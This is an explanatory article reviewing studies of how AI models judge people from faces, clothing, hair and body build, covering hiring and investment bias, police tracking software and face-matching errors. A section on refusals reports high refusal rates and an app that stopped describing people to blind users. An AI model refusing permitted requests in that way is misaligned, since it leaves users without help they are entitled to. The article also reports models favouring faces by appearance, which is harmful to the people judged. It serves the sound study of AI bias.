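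The researchers then asked GPT-4o which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time, and 91% when the faces differed most. The team had tried a larger set of questions and dropped those GPT-4o would not answer, so these results do not measure how often it refuses to name a likely criminal.

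In another experiment, they asked whom to hire as president of a large university, whose technology start-up to invest in and who should manage their retirement savings. They repeated this experiment and the one on competence with three newer models. The table shows how often each model picked the more competent-looking face. "Close pairs" are those that differed by two standard deviations.

| Model | Competence, all pairs | Competence, close pairs | Decisions, all pairs | Decisions, close pairs |
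|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 70% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 84% | 97% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% | 87% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 79% | 89% | 69% |

The close pairs are the most relevant to real life because larger gaps are rarer. If competent looks followed a bell curve, about one in six random pairs of strangers would differ by two standard deviations or more, but only about one in 45,000 would differ by six or more. On close pairs, GPT-4o's hiring and investment advice favoured the more competent-looking person about half the time, while GPT-5's nearly always did, so on this evidence the problem got worse from one model to the next.

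It may have changed again since. By the time the paper appeared in August 2026, all three companies had released newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Lehr and colleagues suggest that the models exaggerate human bias. They estimated from people's ratings of the same faces that a person would pick the expected face in about 63% of the competence trials, whereas GPT-4o picked it in 88%. When GPT-4o rated faces on a nine-point scale, the alterations to the faces explained 81% of the variation in its ratings, but less than 4% of the variation in people's.

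This comparison is not quite fair. The human ratings came from many people with different tastes, while the model's came from one system answering the same question repeatedly. A single person who rated each face 50 times would also look more consistent than a crowd. The researchers acknowledge that greater uniformity may explain part of the gap and call the figures demonstrations rather than precise comparisons.

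The experiments have other limits. The prompts told the models to rely on their instincts when unsure, which may have produced answers that an ordinary question would not. The models saw only two faces, whereas a real employer would normally also provide a CV. Because the researchers asked repeatedly about the same 30 pairs, the evidence is narrower than the number of trials suggests. Still, a model whose answers did not depend on the faces would have picked each one about half the time, and none of the four did so overall.

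Lehr and colleagues think the models most likely learned this from language. GPT-4o might instead have seen the test faces with their ratings during training, but when shown each face separately, it could not say where any of them came from. The result with the monkeys is also evidence against memorised ratings, although that test used only ten photographs of real animals, and some of them may simply have had a friendlier expression.

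The researchers see a gap in companies' efforts to remove bias. They cite evidence that GPT-4o doesn't rate men above women when it advises on hiring for male-dominated jobs, probably because its developers trained it not to. Nobody seems to have trained models not to favor competent-looking faces. Those faces also tend to look more masculine, so favoring them could bring back some of the bias against women that developers had removed.

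### Beauty filters

A halo effect occurs when people assume that someone attractive is also intelligent, honest or capable. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested models for this effect by showing them photographs of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter from a popular selfie app. The people had neutral expressions and wore identical clothes. Human raters had found 96% of them more attractive with the filter and none less attractive.

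The team asked seven small open models (Gemma 3, Phi 3.5, DeepSeek, Molmo, Qwen2, Pixtral and LLaVA 1.5) to choose between two answers in 91 scenarios. A typical question was whether the person in the picture was confident or insecure, and others were about jobs, wealth or immigration status. With three repetitions and every order of the answers, the total was about 7 million questions.

The filter affected the answers in an average of 86.2% of scenarios according to the paper's abstract, or 83.8% according to its results table, which ranges from 79% for Phi 3.5 to 90% for DeepSeek. When the filter changed answers about good and bad traits, it almost always made the models more likely to choose the good trait.

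"Affected" here means that the difference was statistically significant, and with hundreds of faces, even a small difference can be significant. The percentages therefore measure how widespread the halo effect is across questions, not how much a filter would help a particular applicant. A filter may also make people look younger or healthier, so beauty may not explain the whole effect.

Attractiveness also interacted with gender. In five of the seven models, answers about men and women differed more when the pictures were filtered. Whenever gender significantly affected the answer to a question about gender-stereotyped jobs, the models linked men's faces with stereotypically male jobs.

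Gulati's team left out commercial chatbots, partly because the owners of the photographs forbid sending them to such services. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini overrate facial attractiveness compared to human judges*, reports on a study that did test them. The chatbots ranked faces well but scored them higher than people did. For example, if people rate three faces 3, 4 and 5 and a chatbot rates them 5, 6 and 7, the chatbot's ranking matches theirs, but each score is two points too high. The inflated scores would make no difference to a program that picks the most attractive applicant, because it uses only the ranking.

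### Changing only race and gender

Ideally, a test of whether a model treats people differently because of race or gender would compare photographs that are identical in every other way. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* by editing real pictures. They chose eight photographs for each of six occupations: chief executive, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook. An image generator then changed each face into ten versions, a man and a woman from each of five racial groups, while keeping the clothes, pose, background and lighting, which produced 480 pictures.

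In the first test, the researchers showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked who earned more, who was better educated or whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. They asked each question twice, swapping the pictures the second time, and kept only consistent answers.

The direction of the bias depended on the question. Models tended to pick men as the higher earners and women as the safer people to approach. Black women often lost income comparisons, almost regardless of whom they were compared with, while white men often won. When GPT-5 compared two groups on income, its choices differed from an even split by 42 percentage points on average, so one group typically won about 92% of the time. For safety, the average difference was 22 points.

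In the second test, models estimated a person's salary bracket or level of education from a single picture. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-VL all gave men higher salaries, and they mostly gave white people higher salaries than others. For education, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women and Qwen favoured men. A fifth model, DeepSeek-VL2, looks very fair by some measures, but only because it often gave the same answer whatever the picture.

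The third test is the closest to a real decision. The models received an occupation, a short biography and a portrait, and recommended a salary. Each of the 80 portraits for an occupation appeared with each of 50 biographies, so differences in experience could not explain salary gaps between groups. Changing the face could change the salary even when the biography stayed the same, but the effect was too uneven to sum up in one figure. The racial gaps were largest for chief executives, where some models recommended much lower salaries for people who were not white. In other occupations the gaps were often smaller, and some were reversed.

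Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers on their edited pictures with its answers on an older set of ordinary photographs. The salary answers differed much less between groups on the edited pictures, so part of what earlier tests had attributed to race or gender probably came from clothes and surroundings. The education results were mixed, and the gap for Black people was larger with the edited pictures.

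In checks, 97.9% of the edited faces had the intended race and gender, but an edit could also slightly change someone's apparent age or expression. Hausladen's results suggest that even a small change in a smile can matter. The researchers checked for such side effects and found that their main results still held.

### When models refuse to answer

Chen's team discarded 19% of its paired comparisons, mostly because a model refused to choose. Models refuse much more often in some other tests. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) asked models 300 questions from each of four existing tests, such as which person in a picture is more intelligent. Depending on the test, GPT-5 refused 49–97% of the questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81–100%.

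Frequent refusals make the remaining answers hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether a man or a woman looks like the higher earner. It refuses 80 times, picks the man 18 times and picks the woman twice. The model picks the man in 90% of its answers, but in only 18% of all the times it was asked. The first figure measures how biased the answers are, and the second is closer to how often users encounter that bias.

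Whether a model refuses to judge a face depends heavily on how the user asks. In 2025, *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI* obtained trait judgments of faces from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an earlier Claude model. Lehr's team planned 540 questions about hiring and investment and got 529 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team told the model to go with instinct and used artificial faces, either of which may have made refusals less likely.

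A forced choice can show that a model has an association it would normally leave out of its answers, but not how strong that association is. In the CLIP example, a difference of 0.02 in similarity became 88% against 12%, and a program that reports only the winning phrase would pick "trustworthy" every time. Similarly, a chat model with only a slight preference for one face may choose it in every trial. GPT-5's 97% in the hiring and investment questions therefore shows how predictable its choice was, but it might still have rated the two people almost equally.

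Even a slight bias can matter a good deal if an employer's software requires a model to pick one candidate, because the model will favor the same kind of face again and again. If the software lets the model answer that a photograph is no basis for hiring, the bias may never have any effect. Forced-choice results are therefore a reasonable guide to software that requires a pick, but a poor guide to software that lets the model decline.

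Refusals can also disadvantage users. Wolfe and colleagues discuss an app that used GPT-4 to describe pictures to blind people. The app temporarily stopped answering questions about people in photographs because of concern about how the model might describe their faces. Blind users then could not ask about things that a sighted person would see at a glance.

To avoid refusals, Hirota and colleagues attached a portrait to an unrelated task, with a note such as "I've attached my photo". They asked the models to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a technical term or answer exam questions, and none refused. If the answers differed systematically between portraits of men and women, or between racial groups, the photograph was influencing the model when it should have made no difference.

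The team tested 20 models this way. In the stories, the character was more often a mechanic if the photograph showed a man and a nurse if it showed a woman. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to give white users more technical explanations of physics terms than it gave others. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 100, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race in the stories, while the open models scored 21 to 48 for gender and 22 to 28 for race. On the exam questions, GPT-5 scored 0.5 or less.

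The smaller scores may not reflect bias, because even a fair model will rarely score exactly zero. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands, on average, about four heads away from 50. Most of the gender scores for technical explanations were between 2 and 5, so chance could account for much of the difference. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the stories, where the differences were larger and followed familiar stereotypes.

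This method avoids refusals by measuring whether a user's photograph affects the model's help with unrelated requests. It doesn't show how the model would judge a stranger if asked. GPT-5 was among the least biased models in Hirota's tests but the most biased on Lehr's hiring and investment questions. Even within Hirota's study, a model's bias on one task barely predicted its bias on another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. A company that wants to use a model to screen applicants therefore has to test it on that specific task.

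### Guessing "male" when the picture doesn't show

Models also make assumptions when a face isn't visible. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing people at work whose gender couldn't be seen, for example because they wore full protective gear or had no visible face. The researchers tested four small open models (LLaVA, InternVL and two versions of Qwen).

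When the researchers asked the models to describe what the person was doing, Qwen and InternVL almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA sometimes did, and usually described the person as a man. The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" All four models guessed "male" for every firefighter and construction worker. They also guessed "male" for 88–97% of hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Makeup artist was the only occupation for which all four models mostly guessed "female".

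To see where these guesses came from, the researchers examined the models' visual tokens, the sets of numbers that represent each patch of the picture. At each layer, they compared these tokens with the embeddings of words such as "father" and "mother". If most of the 20 words nearest to a token were female, they counted that patch as leaning female.

In pictures of firefighters, the lean toward "male" lasted through all the layers. In pictures of florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, a lean toward "female" built up in the middle layers but fell sharply near the end, and the models usually guessed "male". No occupation leaned male inside the models and came out as female. The researchers call this "suppression".

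Alternatively, the setting, rather than the person, may have produced the female lean. The model may associate patches that show flowers with female words, and if it later disregards those patches, it could be separating the scene from the worker. That would explain why the female signal fades, but not why the model then answers "male" instead of splitting evenly between the two.

The researchers also changed the signal directly. Adding a female pattern to the middle layers turned a male guess into a female one, while a random change of the same size did not. So the internal signal influences the answer, although the researchers have not worked out exactly how the later layers weaken it.

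Training on human feedback does not seem to have created this pattern, since a version of Qwen without such training showed a milder form of the same collapse. This training may have taught models to avoid mentioning gender in ordinary descriptions without removing the underlying associations.

Some search engines and screening tools rank pictures or people directly from a model's embeddings, without generating a description. If those embeddings link a job with one gender, the ranking can reflect that link, and training a chatbot to say "the person" would not change it.

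## What body build, clothing and grooming add

Security cameras often record people from behind, from far away or with their faces covered, but software can still use their build, clothes, hair and way of walking. Grooming also affects software that analyzes faces, because a beard or long hair changes the image it compares. Outfits partly influence how general-purpose AI models assess people.

### Tagging people in video

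Engineers call this task pedestrian attribute recognition. *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2019), a survey of the field, describes it as predicting which items on a fixed list fit a person in a picture, such as short hair, black trousers or a paper bag. The software works much like the face classifiers described earlier, but it starts from the whole body and computes a separate score between 0 and 1 for each attribute. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because one person can have both a hat and a bag.

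*Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2024) introduced a collection of 60,015 pictures labelled with 57 attributes. Labellers choose "fat", "normal" or "thin" based on how a person looks in the picture, not on their weight. The only gender tag is "female", so everyone without it counts as male. Even clothing can be hard to label. *UPAR* (2022) applies 40 attributes to several older collections. Its labellers had to decide whether to count leggings as long clothing, which they did. The colour of a garment on camera also sometimes differed from its real colour.

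*Vision-based Human Gender Recognition* (2012) pointed out that clothes and hair are imperfect clues to a person's sex, since men and women can dress alike and people of one sex dress in many ways. But these clues help software match its labels. *Human Gender Classification* (2015) describes an experiment in which adding hairstyle and clothing to facial features cut errors by 25%, and another in which software classified sex from shoes alone with about 85% accuracy.

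*Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (2026) reports four errors on 3,800 full-body pictures. As with other classifiers, an error here means a disagreement with the labels. The test and training pictures came from the same collection, and *UPAR* notes that clothing varies a lot between places such as markets and campuses, so the software may do worse elsewhere.

Software that analyzes only the face also relies on grooming. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) describes edits to a few faces classified by FairFace. Removing most of one man's facial hair changed the classification to "female", and lengthening another person's hair moved the score toward "female".

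### Recognising an outfit or a walk

"Person re-identification" software connects separate recordings of the same person, which tags don't do. It compares embeddings of whole bodies. Developers usually train it on pictures of the same people from several cameras. If those cameras filmed everyone on one day, the network can succeed by learning to recognise coats and bags, and it may fail when somebody changes clothes.

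Gait recognition is meant to avoid this problem. It usually reduces each video frame to a silhouette, which removes the face and the colours of the clothes, and then turns the sequence of silhouettes into one embedding. But a long coat still hides the legs, and a rucksack changes the outline. *Attribute-Centric Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Gait Understanding* (2026) is part of newer work that links gait with attributes described in words.

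US police already use Track, a Veritone product that combines tagging with tracking. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025), 400 customers, including police departments and universities, had bought it. A user chooses a person's body size, gender, hairstyle, clothes and accessories, and the software assembles a timeline of that person across cameras. In 2025 it worked only on recorded video, but Veritone's chief executive expected a live version within a year.

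Veritone designed its Track software for places where police may not use facial recognition and for footage in which faces aren't visible. Laws on facial recognition often cover "biometric data", which generally means lasting features such as a face, a gait or a fingerprint. Clothing falls outside that definition, and body size is a borderline case. Nathan Wessler of the ACLU objected that tracking someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter is "pretty equivalent to face recognition", because they look the same every day. Veritone calls Track a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of long recordings.

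The Marshall Project (2025) reported that Track can't follow people by skin colour. Veritone, however, told MIT Technology Review that users can't search for a skin colour but the software does use skin tone to tell people apart.

Flock, best known for its number plate cameras, lets police search for people by typing a description instead of choosing from a menu, as Chemello reported in *Surprise, Surprise* (2026). Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as an example and offers alerts when a possible match appears. Flock says the tool keeps a record of searches and does not use facial recognition. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had run at least hundreds of searches for people, with descriptions such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches mentioned race or signs of a person's politics.

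A description can fit the wrong person even when the software makes no mistakes. Suppose 20,000 men pass a city's cameras in a day, one in ten is heavy-set and one in 400 wears a black and white hat. If build and hats are unrelated, five men will fit the description, and at least four of them are not the man police want. An unusual outfit can still be good evidence that two cameras filmed the same man if the sightings are a few minutes and a few streets apart. After a week it is weak evidence, because he may have changed clothes and somebody else may own the same hat.

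### How hair and beards affect face matching

Grooming also helps explain why face matching makes more errors for women than for men. A group including Vítor Albiero and Kevin Bowyer of the University of Notre Dame has studied this in police-style photographs of about 26,000 white and African American people.

In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first examined missed matches, where software fails to recognize that two pictures show the same person. Women's hair more often covers the ears and the sides of the face, and women's faces are smaller on average, so their pictures contain fewer pixels of face. The researchers masked the edges of all the pictures, then paired each woman's picture with the man's picture that had the closest visible face area. On these pictures, the software missed matches for women no more often than for men,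 and sometimes slightly less often.

Make-up had a smaller effect. When the researchers also balanced the share of pictures with make-up, white women's results improved further. In a separate set of web pictures, mostly of Asian celebrities, women still had more missed matches than men after both steps, but the gap had shrunk.

False matches remained more common for women, and Albiero and colleagues suggested that women's faces are naturally more alike. A year later, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), from the same laboratory, found in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* that hair explained much of this gap too. The software scores a bearded man and a clean-shaven stranger as less similar than two clean-shaven strangers. Because only men vary in this way, beards lower men's average rate of false matches.

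Bhatta and colleagues removed pictures of bald or bearded people and paired the remaining men and women whose hair covered almost the same part of the picture. They measured the gap between the sexes with d-prime, the difference between two groups' average similarity scores divided by the typical spread of those scores:

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √((SD₁² + SD₂²) / 2)

The table shows d-prime for pairs of strangers. ArcFace is the widely used method described earlier, and the other matcher was trained on equal numbers of men and women.

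| Matcher and photographs | Before balancing hair | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, African American | 0.509 | 0.129 | −75% |
| ArcFace, white | 0.246 | 0.185 | −24% |
| ArcFace, white, second collection | 0.224 | 0.061 | −73% |
| Balanced training, African American | 0.410 | 0.085 | −79% |
| Balanced training, white | 0.287 | 0.113 | −61% |
| Balanced training, white, second collection | 0.204 | 0.023 | −89% |

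False matches come only from the highest scores, so a drop in d-prime is not the same as a drop in false matches. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold lets through one in 10,000 pairs of different men. A d-prime of 0.509 would then mean about 6.6 times as many false matches for women as for men, and 0.129 would mean about 1.7 times as many. For ArcFace on the first set of white faces, the ratio would fall only from about 2.6 to 2.

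Hair therefore seems to explain most of the gap in five of the six comparisons. Unequal training data explains less of it, since the matcher trained on equal numbers of men and women started with gaps of similar size. But the balanced sets were small, with as few as 344 pictures of each sex. The software Bhatta and colleagues used to detect beards was also unreliable, correctly classifying 81 of 100 clean-shaven white men but only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African American men.

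Women still face a higher risk of a false match even though the cause of the gap has been found, because police databases contain bearded men and long-haired women. The experiments compare women with men of the same race, so they don't explain why the older British police algorithm returned so many more false candidates for Black women than for white women.

Beards help some men and harm others in face recognition. In *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (2023), Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues chose thresholds that gave one false match in 10,000 comparisons for white men and for African American men. They then sorted the pairs of strangers by facial hair.

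| Pair of strangers | White men | African American men |
|---|---|---|
| Both have large beards | 1 in 1,060 | 1 in 2,360 |
| One has a large beard, the other is clean-shaven | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 32,000 |

An innocent man with a large beard is therefore much more likely to match a suspect who also has one. Ozturk and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the match threshold according to how similar the two beards were. In a test on other people, the ratio between the highest and lowest false match rates fell from 25.9 to 1.3 for white men and from 10.7 to 1.8 for African American men. This method depends on measuring beards correctly, but two people who outlined beards by hand agreed on only about 78% of the area.

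*Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024) found that the mix of bearded and clean-shaven pictures in a test can also change how much racial bias the test appears to show. An auditor who compares mostly bearded men of one race with mostly clean-shaven men of another may mistake an effect of beards for an effect of race.

### Changing one detail at a time

General-purpose AI models can react to someone's appearance without a matching face or a search term. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, June 2026) tested how much particular details influence these models. The researchers used an image generator to make portraits of 500 imaginary people of different ages, builds, ethnicities and sexes. Each had a neutral expression and a plain background, with no glasses, hat or make-up.

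A second generator then made about 50 versions of each portrait, changing one detail at a time, such as a beard, a tattoo, acne or a business suit. The researchers checked 90% of the pictures by eye, judged 98% of these to be correct and replaced the others. To save computing time, they tested the models on only 15,726 of the roughly 25,000 pictures.

The researchers showed six open models (LLaVA, Qwen3, Pixtral, InternVL3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4) one picture at a time and asked for a choice between two descriptions, such as "competent" and "incompetent" or "home owner" and "renter". They repeated each of the 25 choices 12 times per picture, varying the order and labels of the answers, for about 28.3 million questions in total.

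To compare groups, the researchers calculated how often a model chose the favourable description for each group. They took the standard deviation of those shares as the spread, then averaged it over the 25 choices. For example, if a model calls 80% of young people, 74% of middle-aged people and 62% of elderly people competent, the spread for that choice is 0.075. For two groups, the spread is half the difference between them. The table shows averages for the six models.

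| | Spread between groups | Choices with a statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.075 | 78% |
| Body type | 0.069 | 76% |
| Ethnicity | 0.038 | 67% |
| Gender | 0.030 | 51% |

The models generally judged elderly and obese people less favourably. LLaVA's judgements varied most with body type, with a spread of 0.119, compared with 0.046 for Qwen3. Developers who check a model only for race and gender bias would miss the larger effect of weight.

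These group comparisons are less controlled than the rest of the study. The researchers compared different imaginary people instead of making the same person older or heavier, so the elderly faces might also have differed from the young ones in expression or attractiveness.

Each edit changes one detail of the same person's appearance. A full beard raised the share of favourable answers by 7.5 percentage points, and red lipstick raised it by 6.8. Acne lowered it by 6.3 points for men and 4.7 for women. About 15 of the 34 edits accounted for nearly 80% of the total change. If all the edits had equal effects, 15 of them would account for 44%.

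Clothing had the largest effects. Worn or distressed clothes typically shifted the answers by 16.7 points, and formal business dress by 12.1. Messy hair also had a much larger effect than slicked-back hair. The researchers compare this pattern to people's tendency to weigh bad impressions more heavily than good ones.

However, the clothing pictures show the whole body, while the original portraits show only the head and shoulders, so any change in the answers could come partly from the wider view. Comparing the outfits with ordinary casual clothes, which also appear in full-body pictures, can reduce this problem.

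| Change in favourable answers, in percentage points | Young | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, compared with the portrait | +2.1 | +5.4 | +9.7 |
| Business, compared with the portrait | +8.5 | +12.6 | +16.3 |
| Worn, compared with the portrait | −17.4 | −17.3 | −14.8 |
| Business, compared with casual | +6.4 | +7.2 | +6.6 |
| Worn, compared with casual | −19.5 | −22.7 | −24.5 |

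Compared with casual clothes, worn clothes have at least three times the effect of business dress, so the wider view had hidden part of the difference. The same comparison casts doubt on Kolli and colleagues' finding that smart clothes help elderly people about twice as much as young people. Business dress helps all three age groups about equally when compared with casual clothes, so most of the extra benefit for elderly people may come from showing their whole body.

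The study has other limits. All the people in the images are synthetic, and the image generators may have drawn "obese" or "worn" in stereotyped ways. The models tested are small, and none is a closed commercial model such as GPT-5 or Claude. The prompt also stated that there was no correct answer and required the models to choose, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

### Clothes as a sign of social class

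Averaged over all the edits, the share of "stylish" answers rose by 24 percentage points and the share of "wealthy" answers by 11, while answers about honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness barely changed. The rise in "stylish" answers is unsurprising, since people usually mean clothes when they talk about style, but the rise in "wealthy" answers is more troubling because a photograph of someone's clothes doesn't show their income.

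Clothes contain some information about income, because good coats are expensive and some well-paid jobs require a suit. But a software engineer may go to work in an old T-shirt, and a cleaner may wear a suit to a wedding. A model that infers wealth from dress will get both wrong. Some people pay a lot for jeans that look worn out, and the study's category of "worn or distressed" clothes doesn't distinguish fashion from poverty.

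Two results described earlier also suggest that software and people infer social class largely from presentation. Models' salary estimates differed less between groups when Chen's team kept clothes and setting the same, and people could hardly guess social class from standardised photographs.

Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the effect of the edits on judgments of personality and social traits fell by up to 58%, while their effect on judgments of wealth, education, home ownership and looks fell by 42%. The second effect may be shrinking more slowly in newer models, but this compares only two models from one company, which also differ in size and design.

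Suppose a letting agent asks a model to rank applicants and includes their photographs. An applicant who can't afford new clothes may rank lower for looking poor, even if the application shows a steady income and no missed rent. Removing race and gender from the application would not prevent this.

Compared with casual clothes, business dress raised favourable answers by 10.4 points for obese people and 5.3 for thin people. The researchers suggest that smart clothes partly offset the models' bias against obese people. If so, heavier applicants would still need business dress to get the treatment that others receive without it. The result is uncertain because the instructions for the clothing pictures did not mention body type, so the image generator may have drawn some bodies slimmer than the original portraits implied.

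### Why racial effects can look small or large

*StylisticBias* found a small effect of ethnicity, whereas Chen's team found large gaps when models compared two people's incomes. Both results can be right because the tests differ in several ways.

One difference is that Chen's team used pairs of people for its income comparisons, while Kolli's team showed one person at a time. Suppose a model puts the chance that one man is wealthy at 62% and the chance for another at 60%. If asked about each man separately, it will call both "wealthy" and the test will find no difference, but if asked which man is richer, it will pick the first every time.

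Another difference is that Kolli's figure for ethnicity is an average over 25 choices, most of which have nothing to do with money, so a large racial gap in a few of them would have little effect on it. Each ethnic group also includes both sexes. If a model favours Black men on some question and marks down Black women by the same amount, the average for Black people will look unbiased. In Chen's income comparisons, Black women were the group that often lost.

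The form of the question can't be the whole explanation, because models still mostly gave white people higher salaries when Chen's team showed them one person at a time and asked for a salary bracket. The two studies also used mostly different models. Running both tests on the same models and reporting results for Black women and Black men separately would show how much each difference in design matters.

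Developers may also have worked harder to remove racial bias than bias about age or weight, which would make ethnicity's effect small in any test with direct questions about one person. *StylisticBias* cannot confirm this because it examined only the models' answers, not their training.

### Scoring applicants in video interviews

Companies were selling judgments based on job applicants' appearance well before chatbots could accept pictures. In 2021, journalists at Bavaria's public broadcaster tested software from Retorio, a Munich company that scored people in short videos on the Big Five personality traits. They hired an actress and changed her appearance between recordings. According to Inverse, the software rated her less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. A bookshelf in the background also made an applicant look more employable.

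Retorio replied that, as in a normal job interview, "these factors are taken into account". That may be true of interviews, but it undermines the reason for buying the software, which Retorio markets as providing a personality profile "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity". Retorio can't reliably keep that promise with a system that changes its assessment when a woman puts on a headscarf, because headscarves are much more common in some ethnic and religious groups than in others.

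A test with one actress can't show how much each item would change other people's scores, or whether the headscarf would always help. Small changes in how she spoke may also have affected the results. A stricter test would digitally add the glasses or the bookshelf to a single recording. The University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine* lets visitors try something similar with their own pictures, and their scores change with lighting, glasses and filters. It uses its own software, so it isn't an audit of any company's product.

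HireVue, a large American seller of video interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. The company had concluded that the visual analysis added too little to justify the concern it caused. It continued to score what applicants said. Glasses and bookshelves are therefore no longer part of the assessment, but an applicant with an unusual accent or a speech impairment may still get a worse score if the software transcribes their speech badly.

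The market is harder to describe in 2026 than when a few specialist companies dominated the debate. Retorio also promotes its software for coaching sales and service staff, where a wrong reading does less harm than one that gets a job applicant rejected. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most software that infers people's emotions at work. The ban doesn't clearly cover personality scores, because a personality trait is not an emotion, but the Act does treat software for selecting job applicants as high-risk.

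Employers also no longer need a specialist product, because anyone can give a general-purpose model stills from interviews and ask which applicant seems more competent. The employer may never test how clothes or weight affect the model's answers, and applicants may not know that their pictures were used this way.

### Headscarves, beards and Black hairstyles

For many people, covering their hair or wearing a beard is a religious duty. Others wear braids or an afro because these styles suit their natural hair. Some people would therefore have to give up much more than others to follow advice to look "neutral" for a camera.

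*StylisticBias* provides little evidence about these groups. Its generators produced pictures with headscarves, afros and braids, but the researchers did not score them. The finding that headwear had almost no effect comes only from beanies and caps, and the results for hairstyles come from messy hair, mohawks and slicked-back hair. These results do not show that a headscarf or an afro makes no difference to these models.

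The omission also shows how bias in one AI system can hide bias in another. Kolli and colleagues left out braids on men partly because the image generator drew them rarely and badly. An auditor who relies on generated pictures can test only the styles that the generator draws well, which are likely to be those common in its training pictures. Photographs of volunteers who change their own hair or headwear would avoid this problem but would cost more.

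Covering the hair probably affects face matching less than covering the face does. *CounterFace* (2024) tested edited artificial faces and found that scarves, headbands and changes of hair colour caused almost no missed matches, even with an older network, while sunglasses and face masks caused more. If that pattern holds, a headscarf that leaves the face visible should have little effect, but a face veil would prevent most matching.

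Results from Ozturk's team suggest that Sikh and Muslim men with full beards would have more false matches with one another than clean-shaven men do, although the team did not record religion. A police search for a bearded suspect in a database with many bearded men is likely to return more innocent candidates at the usual threshold.

Searches by clothing or hair can also single out a group without naming it. A search for a turban would return mostly Sikhs in many British or American cities, and a search for braids or dreadlocks would return many Black people. A company that blocks searches by skin colour therefore blocks only the most direct way to search for a group. Flock keeps records of searches, so an auditor could check how often police use such descriptions, but would need to look for "turban" as well as "Sikh".

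## Whether inferences from appearance can be validated

Software computes an age estimate and a trustworthiness score in much the same way, and the two can look equally precise. Before relying on either, a buyer should check whether it measures the quality it is named after, which psychologists call construct validity, and whether it predicts a separately measured outcome, which they call predictive validity.

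A score can have predictive validity without construct validity, or the reverse. If a company sold a bathroom scale as a "fitness meter", its readings would predict heart disease to some extent, because heavier people have more of it, but they would still measure weight, and a muscular rower would get a poor score. An accurate age estimate has construct validity even if it predicts nothing about how anyone behaves.

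Jacobs and Wallach proposed applying this social science approach to software in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They use "construct" for a quality that nobody can measure directly, such as socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness or the risk of reoffending. Developers have to infer it from things they can observe. This requires assumptions, and the result may not match the quality they had in mind. Fairlearn's guide for developers, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, traces many unfair outcomes to this early step of turning a real-world problem into a task for software.

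### What could prove an inference wrong

| Target | Is there an independent truth? | Where testers can get it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Passports, arrest records, volunteers | A record may carry the wrong name |
| Age | Yes | Dates of birth | Documents may be missing or false |
| Self-described group | Yes, but only the person can supply it | Asking people | The form may lack the right answer, or people may hide it |
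| Character | No single record | Questionnaires, observers, conduct in one situation | Each covers part of the trait or measures something else |

Testers can check software's judgments of identity and age against records. But laws often use age as a rough stand-in for maturity, and there are no records of maturity to check against. Tests of age estimation therefore don't show whether software can tell if a 17-year-old can handle what is on a website.

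A software classification of a person's gender or race is wrong by definition if it differs from the person's own account. Predictions of sexual orientation and political views can be checked the same way, since researchers compare them with what people state. The AUC in those studies therefore measures how well the software predicts people's statements, whichever part of the photograph the predictions rely on.

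Character is different because no single event establishes it. A man may repay every debt and lie to his wife. In the experiments with Swiss francs described earlier, the researchers knew whether each stranger returned the money, but that was one decision in one game. A lender could similarly check whether face scores predict missed payments. If they did, the scores would have predictive validity for that outcome, but the lender wouldn't have measured honesty, because people also miss payments when they lose their jobs.

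### Agreement with observers is not accuracy

Developers of "trustworthiness" software usually train it on observers' ratings and then test it on more ratings. This is circular validation because both steps rely on the observers being right.

Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.7 with observers' ratings, and the ratings correlate at 0.1 with honest conduct. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that the model correlates with conduct at 0.07. That is correct only if the model has picked up nothing about conduct beyond what the ratings contain. In general, if a and b are the two known correlations, the third can lie anywhere between

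ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which here means between −0.64 and 0.78.

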